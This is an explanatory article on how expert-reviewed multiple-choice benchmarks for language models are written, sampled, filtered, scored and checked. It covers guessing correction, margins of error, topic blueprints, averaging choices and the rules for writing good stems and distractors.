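# Expert-Reviewed Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Language Models: How They Are Written, Checked and Misread

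## What is a multiple-choice benchmark, and what must hold for its score to mean something?

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to score language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each question has one correct option and several wrong ones. The model picks an option for each question, a program compares the picks with the recorded answers, and the share that match is the model's accuracy. AI companies publish these accuracies when they release a model, and outside testers rerun the questions to rank models. For the hardest benchmarks, specialists in each field write the questions and other specialists check them.

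Readers tend to infer ability from the score, taking 90% on a set of physics questions to mean that the model knows physics. Whether that inference is justified depends partly on how the authors wrote and checked the questions, and partly on simple arithmetic.

### The parts of a question

Here is a question at about the level of a school physics exam:

*A sealed, rigid flask contains air with a density of 1.20 kg/m³ at 20 °C. What is the density of the air in the flask at 60 °C?*

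- A. 0.40 kg/m³
- B. 1.06 kg/m³
- C. 1.20 kg/m³
- D. 1.36 kg/m³

The part before the options is the stem. The key is the option the author recorded as correct, here C. The other three are distractors, wrong options meant to attract a test-taker who lacks the relevant knowledge, and each comes from a particular mistake. Someone who remembers that warm air expands but overlooks that it can't expand in a rigid flask will get 1.06. Someone who confuses density with pressure, which rises by about 14%, will get 1.36. Someone who divides by three because 60 is three times 20 will get 0.40, a result of mistakes about both the flask and temperature scales.

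Some benchmarks also include an explanation, in which the author gives the reasons why the key is right and sometimes why each distractor is wrong. For the flask question, it would be enough to write that no air enters or leaves and the volume stays constant, so the density does too.

### From borrowed exams to commissioned questions

The format spread mainly because grading is easy and objective. A program can check a letter in a fraction of a second, and no two graders will disagree about whether a model picked C. A written answer about the flask would need a physicist or a second language model to mark it, and either can get it wrong. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 40.0% used multiple choice for at least some of their items, while 18.5% used nothing else. It also notes that models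 can game the format and that the format rarely resembles what people use models for.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), the best-known early collection of multiple-choice questions, in 2020. It has four-option questions in 57 subjects, which students gathered from practice exams and similar material that was free online. Reusing questions saved a great deal of writing, but it also meant that the questions were already on the web, where developers collect training data, and that most were no harder than the exams they came from. By January 2025 models scored above 90% on MMLU, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduced the benchmark of that name.

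David Rein and colleagues commissioned new questions from experts in biology, physics and chemistry for GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A). "Google-proof" means that a clever non-expert with a search engine should still fail. Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially hard questions. Experts with doctorates score 65% on this subset and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%, according to *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently.

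Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) commissioned questions from a much larger group. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI offered a $500,000 prize pool. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, nearly 1,000 specialists from over 500 institutions contributed. The first version had 3,000 questions, and the final set has 2,500 in more than 100 subjects. A question went on to two rounds of expert review only if the leading models of the day had failed to answer it correctly, so low scores at launch were partly due to this selection.

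About 20% of HLE's questions are multiple choice, with five or more options, and about 80% ask for a short exact answer. The overall HLE score therefore mostly reflects how well a model produces answers, and is weak evidence of how well it picks them from a list.

### Correcting for guessing

A test-taker who knows nothing still gets some multiple-choice questions right. The expected score from random guessing is the chance level, 25% with four options, and the usual way to remove it is:

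corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The formula assumes that a test-taker knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest. Accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*) × chance, and solving for *k* gives the formula. For the experts on GPQA Diamond, the result is (0.65 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.53, and for the non-experts it is 0.12. The experts' raw accuracy was slightly less than double the non-experts', but their corrected score is more than four times as high. Even with web access, the non-experts scored only slightly above chance.

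The formula that corrects for guessing treats knowledge as all or nothing, which it rarely is. Someone who can rule out two distractors on every four-option physics question and guesses between the remaining two will score about 50%. The formula converts this to 33%, although they did not know a single answer outright. That may be fair credit for partial knowledge if they used physics to rule out the distractors, but it is undeserved if those options merely looked odd, and the formula cannot distinguish the two cases.

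Raw scores on different benchmarks also aren't directly comparable, because chance scores differ. Guessing on HLE scores at most about 4%, since only a fifth of the questions are multiple-choice and each of those has at least five options. A score of 30% would be barely above chance on GPQA but substantial on HLE.

### The margin of error

Any benchmark is a sample from all the questions that its authors could have written. With a different sample of the same kind, the score would come out a little higher or lower, and the standard error estimates by how much:

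standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the accuracy and *n* is the number of questions. The top GPQA Diamond score on Artificial Analysis' page in October 2026 was 96.3%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark has 198 questions, so the standard error is √(0.963 × 0.037 / 198) = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. As a rule of thumb, the score the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions is within two standard errors of the measured score, or between about 94% and 99%.

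On the same page, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has 95.3%. One question is worth half a point, so the two models are two questions apart, which is well inside the margin. Because both models answered the same 198 questions, comparing only the questions where their results differ would be more precise, but a net difference of two would still be weak evidence that one model is better. HLE has 2,500 questions, so its margin is smaller. A score near 74% has a standard error of 0.9 points.

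The formula treats every question as an independent draw. Ten questions written from one template carry less information than ten unrelated ones, so the true margin of error is wider than the calculated one. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Reliability and construct validity

The standard error bears on reliability, which is whether a score would repeat if someone ran the test again or used new questions of the same kind. An average can stay stable while the individual answers change. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When a family counted only if the model succeeded consistently across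 the variants and across repeated runs, their average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a text-only science benchmark may well show a smaller drop, but a single attempt can still overstate how consistently a model succeeds.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, has safeguards that make it refuse some questions touching on dangerous subjects. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores for it on GPQA Diamond: 93.18% when another model retried the questions that Fable 5 had refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong. The lower score would presumably be repeatable, since the safeguards would cause refusals on much the same questions each time. But it is nearly useless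 as a measure of scientific knowledge, because it mixes what the model can work out with what its developer allows it to discuss. The higher score is also flawed, because part of it belongs to the other model. Someone deciding whether to use Fable 5 in a chemistry department might reasonably prefer the lower score, so validity depends on how a score is used as well as on the questions.

Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered some evidence of construct validity. For a multiple-choice benchmark, that evidence has to cover at least four conditions.

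The questions must represent the subject. If a "physics" set is mostly about gases in flasks, a high score mostly reflects ability on gas problems. Other biases are harder to spot. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so success on it would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which models struggle with.

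Each question must have exactly one right answer, and the answer key must record it. A small change in wording can break this requirement. If the word "rigid" is deleted from the flask question, a reader may picture a sealed bag that swells as it warms. B is then correct, but a model that chooses it loses the point.

The options must not give away the correct answer. If the distractors had been 40, 300 and 5,000 kg/m³, a model could have answered correctly with only a rough idea of how much air weighs, without the reasoning about mass and volume that the author wanted to test.

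Finally, the questions must be new to the model. Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in a model's training data or in pages it can look up, makes the benchmark test memory instead of reasoning. Models did markedly worse on newly written problems similar to those in GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, and Bean and colleagues interpret this as a likely sign of contamination.

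Neither formula accounts for these conditions. A standard error of 1.3 points covers only the chance involved in which questions were sampled. It leaves out wrong answer keys, options that give away the answer, and memorised questions, any of which can change a score by more than 1.3 points.

### Where models stand, and why small flaws now matter

The best models score about 30 points higher than human experts on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called the benchmark clearly saturated in May, and Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its model-ranking index in September for the same reason. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines saturation as the loss of reliable power to tell the best models apart. GPQA Diamond fits this definition, since the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash differ by two questions.

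HLE has more room for improvement, but scores are rising quickly. The best score at its launch in January 2025 was 8%. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% with tools such as web search, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In a table that R&D World (2026) compiled in June, tools raised the score of Anthropic's Mythos 5 from 59.0% to 64.5% and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 41.4% to 52.2%, so scores with and without tools are not comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* already lists the original HLE as a legacy test and uses a refined version, HLE-Diamond, instead.

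A bad question matters more when scores are high. Suppose, for illustration, that four of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions had the wrong answer marked as correct. A human expert who scores 65% misses about 69 questions, so those four would make little difference. GPT-6 Astra misses about seven, so the same four could be more than half of its apparent errors. A model with perfect knowledge of science would then score 98% and rank below a model that scored 100% by memorising the answer key, mistakes included.

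## How do benchmark makers decide which topics to cover, and in what proportion?

A benchmark score supports claims only about the topics its questions cover, so careful authors choose the topics before writing any questions. They record their choices in a blueprint, a table that sets the number of questions for each subtask and difficulty level. A subtask is a named part of the subject or skill that the benchmark claims to test.

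### From a claim to a table of quotas

Benchmark makers start with the claim that the score should support. Suppose a group of physicists wants to say that a model can answer the physics questions a school-leaver should be able to answer. Their benchmark would leave out general relativity and include reading an error bar. If they wanted to say that a model could assist a laboratory technician, much of the topic list would change, although both benchmarks might be called "physics". Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmark papers they reviewed defined what they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the term has several possible definitions or no clear one. They recommend stating what the benchmark leaves out as well as what it includes.

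Benchmark makers then divide the domain into subtasks. For school physics, a syllabus is the obvious starting point. The subtasks shouldn't overlap, or two experts will assign the same question to different subtasks and the number of questions in each will be unreliable. Most benchmarks need this step, since 61.2% of those in the review defined their target as a combination of several abilities. Bean and colleagues advise measuring each ability separately.

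Benchmark makers then decide how much weight to give each subtask. They can go by how often it comes up in real work, which is easy to defend but underrepresents rare problems with serious consequences, such as a drug interaction that a pharmacist sees once a year. They can correct for that by having a panel rate importance, but this relies on opinion. They can also survey practitioners about both frequency and importance, though the result depends on who answers.

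Multiplying each weight by the total number of questions gives the quotas. Here is a blueprint for a 1,000-question physics set, with weights invented for illustration:

| Subtask | Weight | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 36% | 108 | 180 | 72 | 360 |
| Electricity and magnetism | 25% | 75 | 125 | 50 | 250 |
| Waves and optics | 15% | 45 | 75 | 30 | 150 |
| Heat and gases | 11% | 33 | 55 | 22 | 110 |
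| Atomic and nuclear physics | 8% | 24 | 40 | 16 | 80 |
| Measurement and uncertainty | 5% | 15 | 25 | 10 | 50 |

Authors tag each question with its subtask and difficulty as they write it. The question about the sealed flask would go under "heat and gases, easy". The organisers can compare the running counts with the table and ask for more questions in any cell that is short.

### Collecting first and labelling afterwards

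Some benchmark makers gather whatever questions exist and sort them into subjects later, which statisticians call convenience sampling. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks relied on it entirely and another 27.0% in part. They also found that 55.2% made at least partial use of targeted sampling, in which benchmark makers map out the domain and choose questions from its different parts, but only 17.5% used it exclusively. These figures are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

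Existing exams are a convenient source, and they can supply more questions than most teams could afford to commission. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, collected fifteen years of Taiwan's national examinations and extracted 255,854 four-option questions with official answers. They sorted the questions into 148 subjects, from medicine to maritime navigation, according to what each exam paper tested and not which profession sat it.

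The number of questions in each subject depends on how often the ministry examined it and how many of the papers the software could read, so nobody chose the proportions. Cleaning shifts the balance further. In a second pass, Huang and colleagues withdrew 2,180 questions, most of which depended on a missing figure. The losses fell mainly on subjects that rely on images, such as dentistry (277 questions), electronics (166) and diagnostic radiology (142).

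Labelling also can't reveal a topic that no examiner asked about, which a blueprint would show as an empty row. Licensing exams contain nothing on Taiwan's restaurants or whether passengers may drink water on the metro, so the team built a second set of 1,696 questions about everyday life.

For teams that can choose, Bean and colleagues recommend random sampling or stratified sampling, which draws separately from each part of the domain. They point out that a small set chosen this way can have better construct validity than a large one, and it costs less to run.

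### Setting targets from a survey

In *VIALS*, Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026) used targets to set the proportion of each topic in their benchmark. Its 161 tasks test whether models can interpret the images biologists use at work, such as gel blots and plasmid maps. The tasks require short written answers rather than multiple choice, but the same method would suit a multiple-choice set equally well.

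The team surveyed experts about common workflows in the life sciences and used the replies to estimate a target share for each type of image. As tasks came in, the organisers compared the counts with the targets and encouraged the relevant specialists to write more of any type that fell short, until the set matched. The final set has 23 tasks each for phylogenetic trees, flow cytometry plots, blots and cell-counting images, 21 each for plasmid maps and protein structures, 20 for small molecules, and seven classed as "other".

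Those shares are very even. Working biologists probably don't encounter all seven main types about equally often, so the targets were presumably also meant to provide enough tasks of each.

Lau and colleagues then checked whether the tasks resembled real work. Expert reviewers rated them alongside 118 image questions in biology, medicine and chemistry from Humanity's Last Exam, without knowing which set each came from. They judged that 63% of the VIALS images looked like professional work, compared with 22% of the Humanity's Last Exam images. They said they saw that type of image daily or weekly for 33% of the VIALS tasks and 14% of the others. The raters came from the project's own pool of reviewers, which weakens the check a little. Humanity's Last Exam claims to test academic knowledge, not laboratory routine, so the comparison isn't a criticism of it.

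VIALS concentrates on frequent tasks that a specialist can do quickly, and it acknowledges that much professional work involves ambiguous or noisy images. A high score wouldn't show that a model can handle such images.

### Varying the kind of thinking

A blueprint can also set quotas for the kind of thinking a question requires. The usual scheme is Bloom's taxonomy, a 1956 ranking of learning goals from recalling facts up to skills such as analysis. In *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) used it to build about 20,000 questions each on teaching, dietetics and caregiving.

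They began with published guidance, such as the official US dietary guidelines, and had a language model extract individual recommended practices, which experts checked. For each practice the model wrote short scenarios in which someone fails to follow it. Every scenario then produced four questions, one for each level:

- **Remember:** which practice did the person violate?
- **Understand:** which practice best explains why the problem arose? The options become statements of cause and effect.
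- **Apply:** which practice should the person use next time? The options become actions.
- **Analyze:** which practice fits the scenario best compared with the others? Each option lists pros and cons.

Each included level therefore has exactly 25% of the questions. The benchmark leaves out the top two levels, Evaluate and Create, on the grounds that multiple choice can't validly test them.

On the teaching questions, models did best at Analyze, which should be the hardest of the four levels. GPT-4o scored 71% at Remember and 88% at Analyze, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70% and 90%. In dietetics, by contrast, Remember and Apply were easier than Analyze. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a difference between human and model reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the pros and cons in the Analyze options give a model more text to match against the scenario. Testing people on the same questions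 would help separate the two explanations. Until then, a tag such as "Analyze" is best read as a record of what the author intended.

The set is also narrower than its size suggests. The 20,000 teaching questions cover only 36 practices, an average of more than 500 each. The original list had 42, but six were dropped because none of their scenarios passed the automatic checks. In caregiving, the team removed ten practices that it considered too risky to write scenarios about. The practices that are hardest to turn into questions are the most likely to be dropped, so it helps to compare the finished set with the original list.

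### How many questions a subtask needs

Suppose a model scores 70% on both the mechanics questions and the measurement and uncertainty questions in the physics set. The 95% margin (1.96 times the standard error, using the formula in the previous section) is about ±5 points with 360 mechanics questions and about ±13 with 50 measurement questions. The model's underlying ability is probably between 65% and 75% in mechanics, but it could be anywhere from 57% to 83% in measurement. The equal scores are weak evidence that the model is equally good at both.

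Reducing the margin to ±5 points for every subtask would take about 320 questions in each, or more than 1,900 in all. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

Small expert-written sets often have too few questions per topic to compare topic scores precisely. On the VIALS tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% on phylogenetic trees and 15.9% on cell counting, a gap of about 28 points. With 23 tasks in each group, the margin of error on that gap could be as large as ±25 points, only slightly less than the gap itself.

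### A minimum for each of 285 subfields

A common compromise is to guarantee every topic a minimum number of questions. *SuperGPQA* (Du, Yao and colleagues, 2025) covers 285 graduate subfields, grouped into 72 fields and 13 disciplines, and requires at least 50 questions for each subfield. Dance studies, military law, and wood science and technology all have exactly 50.

The team looked for a similar number of reference books in each subfield on the list. At first it let students find the source material, but experts judged much of the result too easy or unreliable, which wasted much of the early budget. After that, only experts chose sources. Students turned the material into multiple-choice questions, the team added some questions from existing benchmarks, and experts reviewed the suspicious ones. Finally, the team reduced the number of questions that models answered easily.

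The finished set has 26,529 questions, 77.2% of them in science, engineering and medicine. According to Du and colleagues, these disciplines yielded more questions that met the standards for quality and difficulty. The team planned a minimum for each subject, but the proportions above it depended on how many questions passed the filters. The team argues that this balance suits a benchmark meant to probe the upper limits of reasoning. That's reasonable, but it means the overall score largely reflects performance in science and engineering.

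The difficulty levels have the same problem, but worse. Of the 7,050 questions labelled hard, about 95% are in science or engineering, while three are in history and one is in sociology. A model's score on "hard" questions is therefore a poor measure of how well it answers hard history questions, and comparing it with the score on "easy" questions mixes up difficulty with subject. The physics blueprint avoids this by giving each subtask its own quota of hard questions.

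Some of the subfields also overlap. Thermodynamics, "thermodynamics and statistical physics" and statistical mechanics are listed separately, so it is unclear where some questions belong. Coverage is uneven too, with 268 questions on traditional Chinese medicine and 87 on psychology. Many of the references were Chinese textbooks in translation, which the authors suspect partly explains why models from Chinese companies did well.

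Fifty questions are enough to show that a model does very badly in a subject, but too few to tell good models apart. The paper still ranks the top five models in each of the 285 subfields, and many of those places probably depend on a few questions.

### Two averages can give two rankings

There are two common ways to combine subtask results into one number. A question-level average counts every question equally, so larger subtasks affect the result more. A subtask-level average takes the mean of the subtask accuracies, so every subtask counts equally.

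Take two models on the physics set. Both score 70% on the four middle subtasks, and they differ only on the largest and the smallest:

| | Mechanics (360) | Measurement (50) | Question-level average | Subtask-level average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 73.1% | 70.0% |
| Model B | 75% | 80% | 72.3% | 72.5% |

Model A correctly answers 18 more mechanics questions than Model B but 10 fewer measurement questions, so it wins the question-level average by eight questions. Model B wins the subtask-level average because measurement counts for a sixth of that score instead of a twentieth. The subtask-level average also has a wider margin of error, about ±3.5 points compared with ±2.8, because it gives more weight to the small subtasks.

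The same thing happens with real models. Du and colleagues reported averages at several levels for models available in early 2025:

| Model | By question | By subfield | By field | By discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.8% | 62.6% | 61.2% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 60.2% | 61.6% | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| o3-mini (high) | 55.2% | 54.9% | 52.1% | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.2% | 51.4% | 51.2% | 53.2% |

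OpenAI's o3-mini is seven points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet when every question counts equally, but about five points behind when every discipline counts equally. It scored 62% in science, where Claude scored 45%, and 37% in history, where Claude scored 54%. Science has 9,838 questions and sociology has 143, so one sociology question counts as much as about 69 science questions in the discipline average.

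Both averages imply a judgment about how much each subject matters. Counting every subtask equally treats sociology as if it mattered as much as all of science, and the result depends on how finely the subjects are divided. Physics has 14 subfields in this list and sociology has two, so physics counts seven times as much as sociology in the subfield average. In the last column, physics is only part of one discipline.

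Benchmark makers with a blueprint can solve this problem because they have already stated how much each subtask should count. They can multiply each subtask's accuracy by its weight and add up the results. The number of questions on a subtask then doesn't have to match its weight. The physicists could write 200 measurement questions to get a usable margin of error and still count measurement as 5% of the score.

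### Discarding the questions that models already answer

Many recent benchmarks drop questions that current models get right. *Humanity's Last Exam* did this and also deliberately emphasised advanced mathematics. There is a strong case for this filtering if the aim is to rank the best models. If every model under comparison answers the same 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, the ranking depends entirely on the other 200, and the 800 only add to the cost. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a set of professional tasks, started with 599 candidates but kept only the hardest groups, because leading models scored too high on the full set to be told apart.

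Filtering out the questions a model answers correctly can change the topic proportions set in the blueprint. Suppose a model answers 90% of the mechanics questions in the physics set correctly, 40% of the measurement questions and 82% of the rest, and the benchmark's makers discard every question it got right. About 172 questions remain. Mechanics has fallen from 36% of the set to 21%, and measurement has risen from 5% to 17%, although the benchmark keeps the same name and the same six headings.

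*ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images as well as text, started with a quota of 200 candidate questions per question type. Its makers then gave priority to questions that at most two of four screening models had answered correctly, which cut the candidates from 2,200 to 1,013. Such a rule leaves fewer questions of the types that the models handle well, unless someone refills the quotas afterwards. All four models had failed 147 of the remaining questions, and the paper warns that such questions may be ambiguous or invalid rather than hard, so people had to review them.

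Coverage can also shrink within a subtask. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that filtering against a model can remove every question on a skill that the task requires but the model has already mastered. The remaining questions may be difficult for reasons that have little to do with the subject. Huang and colleagues had this problem with their everyday-life questions. An early version kept only questions that models couldn't answer without the source text, which left them with questions about registration fees and edition numbers, so they abandoned that version.

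Filtering may even distort the ranking it is meant to make clearer. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested this on two sets of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. After the strongest filtering, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few answers could change a model's rank considerably. When a model was built on the same pretrained model that the filter used, it never moved up the ranking. Filtering with a company's model may therefore put that company's later models at a disadvantage.

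A milder filter seems to do less damage. For the final everyday-life set, Huang and colleagues discarded only the questions that all seven models in a mixed pool answered correctly, which reduced 2,665 questions to 1,696. To test for bias, they repeated the selection, leaving out each model in turn, and scored that model on the questions that remained. Only two models swapped places, and their scores on the full set had been less than a point apart.

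Filtering changed the scores a lot, however. Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used in the selection, scored 72.0% on the full set and 59.0% on the filtered one. A reader who saw only the second figure would underestimate how well the model answers questions about everyday life in Taiwan. The filtered set also didn't stay difficult for long. The seven models had scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on it, but within six weeks 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard had scored above 74.6%, with the best at 91.6%.

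Easy questions can also show when a new model fails at something its predecessors could do, which a ranking doesn't capture. Kelly and colleagues found that the best models are inconsistent on problems people find easy, which suggests that this is a practical concern. Benchmark makers who want a harder test can remove easy questions within each cell of the blueprint and commission replacements until the quota is full again. They can keep the removed questions as a separate section and report both scores, so readers can see how much of a low result comes from the selection.

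## What makes a question and its wrong options well written?

A question on the right topic is still useless if people who know the answer get it wrong, or if people who don't know it can work it out from the wording. Teachers and examiners have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI researchers, and have written plenty of advice about it.

### Rules from educational testing

Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002), in *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, set out 31 guidelines and checked them against 27 textbooks on educational testing and 27 studies and reviews. In 2006 Marie Tarrant and colleagues applied a shorter rubric of 19 rules to nursing exams. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, adopted that rubric for checking AI benchmarks, partly because it leaves out subjective advice such as avoiding trivial material.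 Here are the 19 rules, grouped by purpose:

| Purpose | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Clarity | The stem asks one focused question. It states the whole problem and doesn't leave part of it to the options. The wording is clear. Nothing in the question is irrelevant. The options avoid vague terms such as "often". The stem has no blank to fill in. |
| One right answer | Exactly one option is the best answer. |
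| No giveaways | Every distractor is plausible. Every option fits the stem grammatically. The options are similar in length and detail. The key doesn't repeat words from the stem or combine elements that recur in the distractors. Logic alone doesn't point to the key. The options avoid "all of the above" and absolute terms such as "never". |
| No tricks | The stem avoids "not" and "except". No option combines others, as in "A and B only". Numbers run in ascending order. No option is "none of the above". |

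Breaking a question-writing rule can raise or lower scores. A giveaway helps test-takers who are good at exams but don't know the subject, while a trick or an unclear stem penalises some who do. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* (Al-Faris, Alorainy and colleagues, 2010) calls these two problems "testwiseness" and "irrelevant difficulty". If a benchmark has plenty of both, their effects could offset each other, leaving an average score that looks normal but is a poor measure of knowledge.

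A simple check for clarity is to cover the options and see whether the stem still makes sense. "What are social?", from a published benchmark, fails this check. Common words can also be unclear. *Barriers and facilitators to writing quality items for medical school assessments* cites a survey of 70 UK examiners in which 51 took "always" to mean 100% of the time, but three took it to mean 80%.

The most important rule is that only one option can be right, and published benchmarks break it too. One question asks where you could get something made of wool that can't be worn, and two of its options, a fabric store and a clothing factory, could both be right. Writers usually fix this by adding detail to the stem until only one option fits, as the word "rigid" does in the question about the sealed flask.

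Writers often give away the key by adding qualifications to make sure it is true, which makes it longer than the distractors. *Haladyna (2002)*, an online summary of the 2002 guidelines, also warns against absurd options and words such as "always" and "completely". Other cues are harder to spot. If the options are "hot and wet", "hot and dry", "cold and wet" and "windy", someone who knows nothing should choose "hot and wet", because it shares a word with two of the others.

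Whether someone gets a trick question right can depend on how they interpret the wording. *Creating multiple-choice items for testing student learning* (Haladyna, 2022) gives the example of a question that asks for the longest river in Turkey. The correct answer is the Kızılırmak, and the wrong options are the Euphrates and the Tigris, which are also very long but which Turkey shares with other countries. A student could know all this and still lose the point by misjudging what the question meant.

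The 19 rules don't all matter equally. Listing numbers in the wrong order is a trivial fault compared with including a second right answer. Benchmark makers may break a rule on purpose. Long stems can test whether a model can handle long texts, and "none of the above" can test whether it will reject every other option.

Professional exams often break the rules as well. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* looked at 1,925 questions from university courses and found that only 28.8% had no flaws. Of the 1,682 multiple-choice questions it classified, 22.9% had implausible wrong options, and in 20.6% the correct answer was the longest option. Checking seems to reduce flaws. *Identification of technical item flaws leads to improvement of the quality* reports that the share of flawed questions fell from 67% to 36% and then 21% over three years of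 committee review, although the mix of classes also changed from year to year.

### Building distractors from real mistakes

The 2002 guidelines advise writers to base distractors on students' typical errors. It is easier to make a superficial change to the right answer. Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?*, give the example of turning 4/3 into −4/3. Such an option looks like the right answer, but few students would calculate it. To build a distractor from a misconception, the writer solves the problem correctly, then inserts one common error and follows it through. A student who forgets to invert the divisor gets 1/6 for 1/3 ÷ 1/2 instead of 2/3, so 1/6 is a good distractor.

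The same method works in physics:

*A car drives 60 km at 30 km/h and then another 60 km at 60 km/h. What is its average speed for the whole trip?*

- A. 40 km/h
- B. 45 km/h
- C. 50 km/h
- D. 90 km/h

The trip is 120 km long and takes three hours, so the key is 40. The 45 comes from the misconception that the average speed is the midpoint of the two speeds. The 50 comes from a calculation slip by a student who knows that the time at each speed matters but swaps the times, counting one hour at 30 km/h and two hours at 60 km/h. The 90 comes from adding the speeds. It is the weakest distractor, because a car that never exceeds 60 km/h obviously can't average 90.

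For questions about facts, writers use near misses, which are correct answers to a related question. If the question asks who discovered the neutron, the correct answer is James Chadwick. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, and J. J. Thomson, who discovered the electron, are good wrong options because someone who only remembers that the answer is a British physicist of about that time can't rule them out. Marie Curie would be a weaker option because she wasn't British, and Napoleon would be useless because almost everyone knows he wasn't a physicist.

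Near misses should also be about as well known as the correct answer. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, tested this on factual questions from two university courses and a public science set. They retrieved Wikipedia passages related to the options, without using the question stem, and counted how many were closest in meaning to each option. Always choosing the option with the most passages scored up to 9.0% above random guessing. Writers apparently tend to ask questions with famous correct answers and obscure wrong ones.

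The closer a wrong option is to the truth, the more test-takers it attracts, but the more likely it is that an expert could defend it. Writers need options that tempt someone with partial knowledge but are clearly wrong to an expert. This is fairly easy for calculations, because an incorrect number is clearly wrong. It is much harder for questions about causes or the best course of action, where a wrong option may be partly true.

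### Repairing a question step by step

Here is a question with several of the faults above:

*Pressure cookers, which date from the 17th century, cook potatoes quickly because of an*

- A. magic heating effect
- B. increase in pressure, which raises the boiling point of the water so that the potatoes cook at a higher temperature
- C. water that never boils
- D. all of the above

The stem is only half a sentence, includes an irrelevant date, and uses "quickly" without specifying a comparison. A better stem is "Why do potatoes cook faster in a sealed pressure cooker than in an open pan of boiling water?" A physicist can now answer without seeing the options.

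The correct option should not contain clues that it is correct. In the original question, B is the only one of the first three options that fits grammatically after "an". It is also far longer than the others and repeats "pressure" from the stem. "The water boils at a higher temperature" is enough as the answer.

A well-written question leaves out options that nobody needs to consider. "Magic" is absurd, "never" makes C easy to dismiss, and readers can rule out "All of the above" as soon as they spot one false option.

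Good wrong options are based on real mistakes. Some students remember that pressure affects boiling but get the direction wrong, so "The water boils at a lower temperature" is a good distractor. Others think that water gets hotter the harder it boils, or that vigorous bubbling cooks food faster, so "The water boils harder, at the same temperature" should attract them.

**Writers should try to defend each distractor.** The writer might want a fourth option, such as "The lid keeps the heat in". This is plausible, but a good student could argue for it, because a lid does reduce heat loss and a sealed pot boils sooner. The writer should leave it out and add a fourth option only if a better one turns up.

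The repaired question has three options:

*Why do potatoes cook faster in a sealed pressure cooker than in an open pan of boiling water?*

- A. The water boils at a lower temperature.
- B. The water boils harder, at the same temperature.
- C. The water boils at a higher temperature.

The repaired question is probably harder than the original for people who don't know the physics and no harder for those who do. It still needs a trial, because the writer is only guessing which mistakes people make.

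### Checking who chooses each distractor

A distractor works if people who lack the knowledge choose it and people who have the knowledge don't. Test makers check this by giving the questions to a large group, ranking the group by total score, and comparing the choices of the strongest and weakest members. Here are invented results for the question about the car:

| Option | Strongest 100 | Weakest 100 |
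|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h (key) | 84 | 30 |
| 45 km/h | 12 | 51 |
| 50 km/h | 4 | 17 |
| 90 km/h | 0 | 2 |

Many more weak students than strong ones choose 45 and 50, so both work as distractors. Fewer than 5% of students choose 90, and test makers often count a distractor chosen that rarely as nonfunctional. The share of students who choose the correct answer is 54 percentage points higher in the strong group than in the weak group. This gap is one measure of the question's discrimination, which is how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

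If a distractor attracted more strong students than weak ones, the writer should check the question for a flaw before assuming the strong students were wrong. The answer key may be wrong, or those students may have noticed an interpretation that the writer missed.

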